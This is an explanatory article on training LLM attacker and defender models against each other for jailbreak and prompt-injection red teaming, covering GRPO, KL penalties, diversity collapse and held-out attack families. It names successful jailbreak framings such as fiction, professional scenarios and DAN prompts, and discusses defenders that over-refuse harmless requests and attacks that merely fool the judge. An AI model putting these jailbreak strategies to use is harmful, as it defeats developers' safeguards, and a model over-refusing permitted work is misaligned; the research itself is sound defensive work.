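# Keeping the attacker diverse when attacker and defender models are trained against each other

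## How attacker and defender models are trained against each other

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests and to disregard instructions from people with no authority to give them. But someone who rewords a request, or plants an instruction in a web page, can sometimes make a model do what it was trained not to do. Red teaming means deliberately looking for such failures before someone malicious finds them. At first, people did this mostly by hand.

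Co-training trains an attacker model and a defender model together. The attacker learns to write inputs that make the defender fail, and the defender learns to resist those inputs while still doing legitimate tasks. A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a few lines of code, decides whether each attack succeeded. The hope is that the attacker will keep finding new weaknesses as the defender learns to resist earlier attacks.

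### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and tries to get content that the developer has disallowed, for example by presenting the request as part of a story or writing it in code. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, search result or file that the model reads on behalf of the user, who is usually the victim.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different judges. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces seriously unsafe text, which a general classifier can often recognise. An injection can aim at anything the user did not want, even a reply in the wrong language, so no single classifier can recognise every successful injection. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) addressed this by having a language model write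 a separate criterion for each goal, which the judge applies as a yes-or-no question.

The vocabulary is not settled. Some authors also use the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. An earlier edition of the attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, classed all jailbreaking as prompt injection. Willison called this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog note on that edition. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection in separate sections.

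### One round of training

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a complete loop for jailbreaks, built from openly available models. The attacker is a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender is a smaller model, Phi-4-mini.

Tava drew 96 harmful requests, or goals, from AdvBench, a public collection, and used the same 96 throughout a run. In each round, the attacker receives each goal with a note that this is an authorised safety evaluation, and writes 16 attacks for it without a list of strategies to choose from. The defender answers all 16, and the judge marks each answer 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not. After all 96 goals, a total of 1,536 attacks, the attacker's weights are updated. The updated attacker then writes a new batch against the same defender and is updated again. The defender trains only after this second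 pass, on attacks that worked. Each run lasted twelve rounds.

The attacker's update uses policy-gradient reinforcement learning. The "policy" is the attacker model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The trainer samples text from the attacker, gets a score for it, and adjusts the attacker's weights so that tokens in high-scoring text become more probable and tokens in low-scoring text become less probable. The update needs only the score, so the trainer can treat the defender and the judge as black boxes.

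But well scored compared with what? PPO, an older algorithm, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it and compared each output with the others that the model had written for the same prompt. This is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, and it is what Tava's attacker used. Its central quantity is the group-relative advantage:

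advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attacks succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. Every token in an attack gets that attack's advantage, so the whole text becomes more or less probable together. Other outcomes give other pushes:

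| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A successful attack carries the most weight when few others in its group succeed. If all 16 attacks succeed or all 16 fail, the group provides no learning signal. In Tava's runs, only 39% of groups provided a signal at the start of training, compared with 89% by the end. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly explains that GRPO needs many samples because an output's advantage depends entirely on the other outputs in its group.

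With a yes-or-no reward like this one, the advantage depends only on success. Four successful attacks each get an advantage of +1.73, whether they work in four different ways or are paraphrases of one trick.

The judge's mistakes also feed straight into training, because an attack that merely fools the classifier earns the same reward as one that really works. And the usual summary of an attacker's progress, the attack success rate or ASR, needs careful reading. It can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of goals on which at least one of several attempts succeeds. The second of Tava's three trained attackers succeeded on 58% of a set of development goals with its first attempt and on 100% of them within eight attempts. (Both figures are against the original defender, before any co-training.)

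### The KL penalty, LoRA and DPO

Training on reward alone can move a model far from its starting point, and even away from sensible language. To limit this, trainers add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty compares the model in training, token by token, with a frozen reference model, usually a copy of its starting point. If r is the reference model's probability of a token divided by the trained model's, the estimate in *DeepSeekMath*, which Tava also uses, is r − ln r − 1. This is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise.

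If training has doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, r is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. This estimate is then multiplied by a weight, which was 0.005 in Tava, so the penalty for the doubled token is about 0.001. That is small next to the advantage of 1.73 for a success in the example above, so the model can still change a great deal during training.

Tava trained both models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices, stored as the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, which Tava used, the correction to a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 160,000 entries, compared with 25 million in the matrix itself. Switching the correction off gives back the starting model, so the KL penalty doesn't require keeping a second copy in memory as the reference.

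The defender in this loop learned by a different method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and needs no numerical score. For each answer, it divides the answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under a frozen reference model, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. The loss falls as the better answer's log-ratio rises relative to the worse one's. Each attack that got past Tava's defender supplied such a pair, with a short refusal as the better answer and the harmful reply as the worse. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, criticise DPO for relying on fixed preference data and so failing to adapt. This criticism applies much less inside a co-training loop, because every round produces new pairs.

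A defender that trains only on attacks can easily win by refusing everything. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the usual side effect of this kind of training, so a low ASR means little unless over-refusal is also measured. Tava added training pairs built on harmless requests, with the helpful answer marked as better than the refusal. At every check, the defenders refused at most two more of 56 harmless test prompts than they had before training. Liu and colleagues give their attacker harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It rewrites the harmless ones to look suspicious and is rewarded if the defender refuses them. A defender against prompt injections can fail in a similar way, by dropping the user's task whenever a document contains anything odd.

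### From fixed collections of attacks to co-training

The basic arrangement of attacker, target and judge goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the judge was a classifier for offensive replies. Without any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Training the attacker with reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but the chatbot stayed the same throughout.

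Developers have often done safety training on fixed collections of known attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released one with 38,961 entries. According to *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), building such a collection typically takes dozens to hundreds of annotators, writing over several iterations. A model trained on a fixed set learns to deflect the attacks in it, but *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that an adversary who adapts turns to some other weakness. Updating the model may also create weaknesses that did not exist when the annotators wrote the attacks.

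Ge and colleagues at Meta responded by updating both models. In each round, their attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before. The variations that drew unsafe replies became training data for the attacker, and the replies that scored well on both safety and helpfulness became training data for the target. Both models learned by imitating these selected examples (supervised fine-tuning), without reinforcement learning. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe replies to adversarial prompts had dropped by as much as 84.7%. The comparison model had had little safety training, so there was plenty of room to improve.

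Two projects from 2025 replaced these separate rounds with continuous training of both sides. Liu and colleagues used self-play, in which a model learns by playing against itself, its copies or other models training alongside it. In their case, a single model played both attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) kept the attacker and defender as separate models and trained them at the same time, using preferences instead of scores. The approach reached frontier production models in 2026, when OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on prompt injections from an attacker that had learned through self-play (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

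### Diversity collapse

Diversity collapse is when an attacker loses distinct strategies during training while its success rate holds or rises. The most successful attacker that Perez and colleagues trained kept repeating one kind of question that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". This happened under the weakest KL penalty they tried. A stronger penalty made the questions about as varied as those of paid human adversaries, but somewhat less successful. Training the defender alongside the attacker may slow the collapse but does not reliably stop it. Liu and colleagues found their co-trained attacker 17.8% more diverse, on a measure of semantic similarity, than one trained against a fixed defender, but the fixed-defender attacker was a weak baseline because it had itself converged on a few themes. In Tava's co-training runs, requests framed as fiction or as a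 hypothetical rose from 14% of successful attacks in the earliest batches to 63% in the last, according to an automated labelling.

An attacker that lacks diversity harms the defender, which learns only from the attacks it receives. Suppose nearly all of them belong to one attack family, meaning they use the same strategy, such as fictional framing. The defender can block them by refusing anything that looks like fiction, including harmless stories, without getting better at recognising harmful requests in other forms. Attacks from an unseen family, which the trainers keep out of all training and use only as a test, may then succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their co-trained defender did poorly on jailbreaks unlike those it had trained on, though they did not test the explanation. The training curves would not reveal the problem, because the attacker's success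 rate drops in the same way whether the defender has blocked the attacker's main strategy or become robust in general.

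## Why an attacker rewarded only for success settles on a few strategies

An attacker rewarded only for success can lose its variety even when the training code and the judge both work perfectly. If two strategies both work fairly often but one works slightly more often, every update shifts the attacker towards that one.

### Two framings with different success rates

Suppose an attacker can present a harmful request as fiction or as a professional task. The fictional framing gets past the defender 80% of the time and the professional framing 60%. At the start, the attacker uses each framing in half of its attacks.

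The mathematics is simplest for the natural policy gradient, a form of policy gradient that measures the size of a step by the change in the model's output probabilities, not by the change in its weights. When the model chooses from a fixed list of options, each update follows this rule:

new share ∝ old share × exp(step size × success rate)

The shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that this rule is identical to multiplicative weights, a classical algorithm for repeatedly choosing among options.

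The rescaling cancels out when we compare two options, so each step multiplies the odds of fiction against the professional framing by exp(0.2 × step size), where 0.2 is the gap between their success rates. With a step size of 1, the factor is only about 1.22, but it compounds. Fiction has a 73% share after 5 steps and 88% after 10. After 20 steps the odds are exp(4), or about 55 to 1, which gives fiction a 98% share. By then the attacker's average success rate has risen from 70% to just under 80%, but it has almost abandoned a strategy that still worked more than half the time.

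This is a general feature of training language models on reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that the reward objective treats the model as a means of finding the best action, whereas a language model is supposed to represent a range of texts. If one text scores highest, the optimal model puts all its probability on that text, even if it explored every alternative perfectly during training.

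### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty limits the narrowing by lowering the attacker's reward as it moves away from its starting point. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) showed that if training reached the exact optimum, each text's probability would be proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward ÷ penalty weight). With a penalty weight of 0.1 applied to the whole text, the odds of fiction over the other framing are exp(0.2 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4 to 1, so fiction's share of the attacks settles at 88%.

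So a weight of 0.1 would keep the weaker framing in use. But the result is very sensitive to the weight. At 0.005, the value that Tava used, the same formula gives odds of exp(40), more than 10¹⁷ to 1. (The comparison with a real run is loose, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and estimates the penalty in its own way.)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty leaves every option with some probability and concludes that it prevents collapse. But that probability can be as small as the one in 10¹⁷ in the figures above, and an attacker will never write an attack that improbable, so the defender will never train on it. A stronger penalty also makes the attacker succeed less often. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on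 the training tasks. In the two-framing example, the attacker at the 88% optimum succeeds 77.6% of the time, compared with 80% if it used only fiction.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that if two strategies succeed equally often, the optimal attacker uses them in the same ratio as the reference model does, whatever the penalty weight. A strategy that the untrained attacker uses once in a thousand attacks therefore stays rare relative to a common one that succeeds just as often.

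These calculations simplify by treating each framing as one option with a fixed chance of success. If instead 80% of the fictional attacks always worked and the other 20% never did, an attacker that could tell them apart would keep the working attacks from both framings, and fiction's share at the optimum would be only about 57%. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases, because an update that makes one fictional attack more likely tends to make similar ones more likely too.

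### Why the weaker framing is slow to return

Now suppose the defender learns to block fiction completely, while the professional framing still works 60% of the time. With exact success rates, the attacker would switch quickly. The odds would shift toward the professional framing by a factor of exp(0.6) per step, and the two framings would be equally likely again after about seven steps.

Real training has to estimate success rates from the attacks that the attacker writes, and only 2% of them now use the professional framing. The chance that a group of 16 attacks contains none of these is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. In such a group, every attack uses the fictional framing and fails, so every advantage is zero. Some professional attacks also fail, so only about 18% of groups contain a success.

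That may still be enough. In a batch of 96 goals, around 17 groups would contain a success, and a lone success in a group of 16 gets a large advantage. But if the professional framing had fallen to 0.1% of attacks, only about one group per batch would contain a success, so a collapse is much easier to stop early than to reverse.

Recovery is slower still under the ordinary policy gradient. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the logarithm of the odds between options i and j then changes at the rate

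pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an option's current share and a is its advantage, here simply its reward minus the average reward. A rare option has a small p, so it gets a small push however well it works. In the example, the ordinary gradient would take about 150 steps to reach 98% fiction, compared with 20 for the natural gradient. Once the defender blocked fiction, it would need about 50 steps to bring the framings level again, compared with seven. In harder problems the delay can be extreme: *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives cases where the ordinary gradient takes exponentially long or worse, and explains that progress stalls while the model's probability for the best action is too close to zero. GRPO on a large network follows neither formula exactly, so the step counts are only illustrative.

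Random sampling makes the loss of diversity worse. When updates are computed exactly, the natural policy gradient leaves every option with some probability after any finite number of steps, as *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes. But *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with sampled updates, small enough steps and no KL penalty, GRPO eventually concentrates on a single option with probability 1.

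Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. Each strategy's share should then settle in proportion to its success rate, which would give 57% and 43% in the example. They tested this on a grid task, on puzzles with several valid answers and on molecule design, but not on attackers. Applying it to an attacker would require labelling the strategy behind each attack, so that the training process can count how often each strategy appears.

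### AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues observed this narrowing in AdvGRPO, a co-training method they published in June 2026 and revised in October. They trained attackers from three Qwen models, with 7, 9 and 14 billion parameters. Some attackers wrote a single message, and others held a conversation of up to three turns in training and five in testing. The 9-billion-parameter model reasoned before writing.

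Their reward has several parts, or channels. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, acts as the judge and gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10. For the attack channel, it scores the defender's reply for relevance to the harmful goal (a), harmfulness (c) and detail (d), and the reward is

a × (c + d) ÷ 200

A reply with scores of 8, 6 and 6 earns 0.48. An irrelevant reply earns nothing, however detailed it is. A second channel, with half the weight, scores the attack for faithfulness to the goal, fluency and compliance with the strategy instructions in the attacker's system prompt. The reasoning attacker has a third channel, also with half the weight, because the untrained model tended to refuse in its reasoning before writing anything. On harmful goals, the defender earns 1 minus the attack reward. Half of its training goals are harmless, and on those it earns a score for relevant and detailed help.

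Simply adding up the channels could let one dominate the update. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each channel separately before combining them.

No channel rewards variety. The second may discourage it by rewarding the attacker for following its instructions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try training with several different system prompts. But that reward can't fully explain the loss of variety, because Tava's attacker also settled on a few strategies when it was rewarded only for success and had no strategy instructions.

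The attacker first trains alone for 200 steps. It then trains with the defender, Qwen2.5-7B, for up to 500 steps, and the two models take turns updating, switching every ten steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the defender from the point where the attack reward levelled off, reasoning that further training would only risk fitting it to the attacker's narrow set of strategies.

The attackers became very effective. The table shows ASR, the share of goals on which the attack succeeded, against GPT-4.1 before and after attacker-only training. HarmBench is another public collection of harmful requests, and the AdvBench goals were held out from training.

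| Attacker | AdvBench, before → after | HarmBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, one message | 15.8% → 72.5% | 29.0% → 69.5% |
| 7B, conversation | 27.5% → 90.0% | 37.0% → 84.5% |
| 9B, reasoning, one message | 0.0% → 79.1% | 0.5% → 71.0% |
| 14B, one message | 23.3% → 79.1% | 33.0% → 79.5% |
| 14B, conversation | 59.1% → 90.0% | 60.0% → 91.0% |

The conversational 14B attacker also succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against three models it had never trained on. Removing a model's refusals was not enough to produce a comparable attacker. Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed succeeded on about 14% of goals with a single message. An attacker with only a few strategies can therefore succeed often against many models, so a high ASR, even against unfamiliar defenders, is not evidence of diversity.

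### How the co-trained defenders did

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the defenders on four sets of jailbreaks. HarmBench includes attacks computed in advance, WildJailbreak draws on tactics that real users have tried, and WildGuardTest was originally made to test moderation tools. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", consists of jailbreaks collected from the internet. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of test prompts that drew harmful content, so lower is better.

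| Defender (all Qwen2.5-7B) | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |

Self-RedTeam is the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, and AdvGame is the preference-based method from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*.

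The larger attacker produced a defender that was safer on all four sets but refused more harmless prompts. On harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, the defender's compliance fell from 99.2% before training to 95.6% with the 7B attacker and 88.8% with the 14B one. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, from 73.5% before training to between 73.3% and 73.4% after.

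Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed one component at a time. They trained each version for 300 steps with three random seeds, and the table gives the mean ASR with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Channels added up without GDPO | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
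| Turns of one step instead of ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| Untrained attacker at the start | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

The full method has the lowest mean in every column, tying with the one-step version on WildGuardTest. But with three seeds and standard deviations of up to 17 points, most of the individual differences could be chance. The best-supported conclusion is probably that starting with a trained attacker helps, since leaving it out gave the worst mean on all four sets.

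### Why raising token entropy did not bring back other strategies

An obvious way to make an attacker less repetitive is to make its choice of words less predictable. Token entropy measures this unpredictability. At each position in the text, it equals −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability. It is zero when one token has probability 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

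Bullwinkel and colleagues compared two ways of keeping the attacker's entropy up. The first was an entropy bonus, an extra reward for unpredictability. It applied only to the first five tokens, where they expected the attacker to commit to a strategy, and only when average entropy fell below 2.0. The bonus grew when the attacker was doing badly. The second method, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), adds no reward but reweights the tokens in an update so that the effects of those that would raise entropy and those that would lower it cancel.

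Three 14B attackers trained for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, and their training differed only in how it handled entropy. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every AdvBench test goal.

| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| ASR, share of attempts | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
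| Embedding diversity (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the attacks have in common. Embedding diversity is the average distance between the vectors that another model produces to represent the meaning of attacks for the same goal.

The bonus clearly changed the wording, as the fall in Self-BLEU shows, but it changed the meaning much less and lowered ASR by about ten points. It was also hard to tune. A maximum weight of 0.1 kept entropy moderate, but at 0.15 entropy rose sharply and the attacks became incoherent. OPEFO changed little because the effects that raised and lowered entropy were already almost in balance.

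Bullwinkel and colleagues also read samples of the attacks. Nearly all of them used a thriller or crime novel as the frame, both without entropy control and with OPEFO. With the bonus, the frames included documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work, but each attack still placed the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

Why did the bonus have so little effect on strategy? The total entropy of an attack has two parts:

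entropy of the text = entropy of the strategy + entropy of the wording once the strategy is fixed

The entropy bonus rewards variety of strategy and variety of wording equally, but variety of wording is much easier to increase. An attacker that always uses fiction but chooses among four equally likely synonyms at each of its first five positions has an average entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39, over those positions. Another attacker picks one of two strategies with its first token, at even odds, and then always writes the same text for that strategy. Its entropy is ln 2 at the first position and zero at the other four, an average of about 0.14. The bonus is therefore ten times larger for the first attacker, although only the second varies its strategy. Swapping synonyms also doesn't reduce attack success, whereas switching to a weaker strategy does.

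According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), earlier research had already shown that an entropy bonus can't prevent collapse once a model is confident in a solution that isn't the best.

The claim that strategy hardly changed is less certain than the measurements of wording, because it comes from reading samples rather than counting strategies, and it depends on where one draws the line between them. Tava's labels put fiction and an invented backstory in different families, so a move from crime novels to professional training courses would count as a change. Each method also had only one training run. Still, even a generous count would give the attacker only a handful of related frames. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the training signal has to refer to strategies directly, for instance by rewarding novelty.

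### Does the narrow attacker explain the weakness on DAN?

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their defender did poorly on DAN because it had trained against a narrow attacker. Co-training with the 14B attacker cut the attack success rate (ASR) by about three-quarters on HarmBench and WildJailbreak and by more than 90% on WildGuardTest, but by only 39% on DAN. Moving from the 7B to the 14B attacker lowered ASR by more than ten percentage points on WildJailbreak but by less than two on DAN. We would expect this pattern if a stronger attacker gave the defender better practice against the same few strategies.

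But they never trained a defender against a more diverse attacker, which is the comparison needed to test the explanation. Comparing AdvGRPO with AdvGame, which reached 10.3% on DAN, is not a substitute because the two methods differ in too many other ways. AdvGame took its training requests from WildJailbreak, while AdvGRPO used AdvBench. AdvGame's judge compared two replies at a time, while AdvGRPO's scored them one by one. The tests also differed. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's scores from its paper, where the untrained Qwen model had an ASR of 69.6% on WildJailbreak, but the same model scored 85.9% in their own evaluation.

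Ablations in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* show how much such details matter. All of these defenders started from the same Qwen model:

| Version of AdvGame | ASR on DAN |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.3% |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 20.7% |
| Latest models write the training text, not a running average of them | 25.0% |
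| GRPO instead of preference learning | 31.7% |

AdvGRPO has all the features in the last three rows, and its 24% to 26% on DAN falls within their range. The method could therefore explain the whole gap, even if attacker diversity played no part. These changes may also have worsened the results partly by narrowing the attacker's range of strategies, but the ablations do not measure diversity.

Results also depend on the choice of defender. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard version of AdvGame nearly eliminated successful attacks on WildGuardTest but lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on DAN only from 49.3% to 42.0%. The GRPO version lowered ASR on DAN to 0.3%, but the trained defender complied with only 45.6% of harmless jailbreak-like prompts, compared with 98.8% before training. A low ASR on DAN can therefore mean that the defender refuses any prompt that looks unusual.

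The explanation is plausible but untested. A proper test would involve training the same defender, on the same goals and with the same judge, against two attackers that succeed equally often but differ in how many strategies they use. It would need many seeds, because AdvGRPO's results on DAN varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 6 points. With three seeds per attacker, a difference of less than about ten points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

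### Collapse, cycling and a defender that is too strong

Collapse onto one strategy is easy to confuse with two other failures of co-training, and they need different remedies.

In a collapse, the attacker keeps using one strategy because it still works, whereas in cycling the attacker changes strategy and the defender forgets what it learned earlier. Suppose the attacker uses almost nothing but fiction until the defender blocks it, then switches to the professional framing. The defender now trains only on professional attacks and may lose its resistance to fiction, at which point the attacker can return to fiction. Any single batch looks like a collapse because almost all its attacks use one framing. Over the whole run, the attacker uses both framings, but the defender never resists both at once.

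Researchers can detect cycling by saving old attacks and rerunning them on the current defender. If attacks that an earlier defender had learned to block start working again, the defender has forgotten how to block them, and the usual remedy is to train it against past attackers. Reward curves alone can't show whether cycling is happening. The rewards in AdvGRPO fluctuated until about step 500, which could reflect cycling, ordinary noise or real adaptation. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* also reports large fluctuations in the GRPO version of AdvGame and treats them as a sign of unstable training. The paper proves that an idealised version of its game has a single equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy, but the proof does not guarantee that real training will reach it.

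Finally, the defender can be so strong that the attacker has nothing to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated when both models started without prior training, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight attacks contains at least one success only about 8% of the time. Partial credit for near misses, as in AdvGRPO's graded reward, helps only if some replies are better for the attacker than others. If the defender flatly refuses every time, every attack still scores zero.

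An attacker in this position may remain quite diverse because no reward pushes it towards any particular strategy. High diversity is therefore a good sign only if some attacks succeed. The clearest symptom is an ASR near zero together with a fall in the share of groups that provide a learning signal. A defender that has become robust would produce the same curves, so the trainer also needs to test the defender with a separately trained attacker. If that attacker succeeds, the original one was too weak, and it is better to start again with a stronger attacker than to reward the weak one for variety.

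## Defining attack families and measuring attack diversity

Before training starts, the trainer needs to list the attack families and choose which ones to hold out for the final test. Once the defender has trained on a family, that family can no longer serve as an unseen test. And someone who defines the families after seeing the results may unintentionally do so in a way that favours the defender.

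### Choosing the list

A useful list of attack families sorts attacks by how they work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses four broad groups, eight categories and seventeen specific mechanisms, and assigns each attack to its dominant mechanism. It lists hazards, such as violent crime and privacy violations, separately because the same mechanism can serve any harmful purpose. A story about weapons and a story about fraud would count as different families if the list mixed mechanisms with hazards.

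How someone found an attack is also a separate matter. GCG, for example, is a program that searches for strings that break a model's refusals. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, treat GCG as a search method and class the strings it produces as obfuscation. They collected attacks from 932 papers and found GCG under 29 names. Anyone who lists attacks by their names in the literature could easily put the same attack in both the training set and the reserved set.

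There is no single correct list of attack families. Tava used seven families, Liu and colleagues used 35 tactics, and the taxonomy of Iyer and colleagues has 507 entries. *SoK* (2026), which maps prompt injections, splits the MLCommons category for role play and templates across two of its own groups. So whether a family counts as unseen depends partly on the list. If a trainer reserves role play for testing but trains on fiction, the defender has already practised on attacks similar to those in the test. Reserving a whole branch of the list, including the neighbouring families, is safer.

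People also disagree about how to classify individual attacks. Two annotators who labelled the same 115 attacks for Iyer and colleagues agreed on the broad type 86% of the time, and less often on the exact entry. About a fifth of newly reported attacks did not fit any existing entry, so the list needs an "other" category, and someone has to read the attacks placed in it.

### Degrees of novelty

A test attack can be new to the defender in several ways:

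| What is new | Example | How to arrange the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same crime-novel framing, paraphrased | Hold back some attacks at random |
| Harmful goal | A crime novel about a different crime | Split the goals before training |
| Attack family | The request in code instead of in a story | Reserve every attack that uses the strategy |
| Attack surface or domain | An instruction in a calendar invitation instead of a web page | Reserve an input channel or type of task |
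| Attacker | Someone who probes the finished defender and adapts | Freeze the defender and search for new attacks against it |

Many published tests cover only the first two rows. Tava, for instance, split the 520 AdvBench goals into 286 for training, 26 for development and 208 for testing. This makes the test goals new, but the strategies can be the same as in training.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) splits its data by attack family. It uses four published methods for extracting a developer's hidden instructions, and tests the detector on each method in turn after training and validating on the other three. The detector caught 99.98% of attacks from the held-out method, but all four methods pursue the same goal and may resemble one another. In co-training, each rotation would need a complete new run, so most trainers will have to hold out a few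 families once and accept that the result depends on which ones they picked.

A new attack surface can matter as much as a new attack family. Iyer and colleagues divided attacks into 24 combinations of target and technique, then checked which ones three well-known benchmarks cover. HarmBench tests only for harmful text, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test only injections hidden in outside data. Together they cover at most six of the 24 combinations, with no overlap. A good score on HarmBench is therefore no evidence that a defender will resist an instruction hidden in an email.

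Results against one adaptive attacker may not carry over to another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a genetic search, which mutates and recombines prompts, and an attacker driven by a language model. The genetic search got past a guard model in 3% of attempts and the language-model attacker in 19%. Against a system prompt that urged the model to refuse, the genetic search succeeded in 75% of attempts and the language-model attacker in 7%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per goal and the language-model attacker only 24. Still, testing with the genetic search alone would have made the guard look much safer than it was.

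The test also needs harmless requests written in the style of each reserved family. Maple and colleagues found that three of their eight systems gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain form, possibly because these systems refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

### How a reserved family leaks into training

The attacker itself can introduce a reserved family into the defender's training data. Its pretraining data includes material about jailbreaks, so it can write attacks from that family without being shown any. Tava gave the attacker no list of strategies, yet its 20 successes before training included 13 requests for a change of format, six attempts to override instructions and one disguised request. About four of the 541 successes in the first three batches of each run (0.7%) were claims of authority. If Tava had reserved that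 family, those four attacks could have ended up in the defender's training data.

The trainer can also introduce an attack family by accident, because the strategy list in the attacker's instructions may include it, or the seed prompts (the example attacks that the attacker starts from) may. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, notes that many attack collections reuse prompts from a small number of earlier sources.

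The defender may also have been exposed to a reserved family before co-training. According to *Gate AI* (2026), the pretraining data of modern models almost certainly includes the public prompt-injection datasets. The trainer should therefore test the defender on the reserved families before co-training and attribute only the change from that baseline to co-training.

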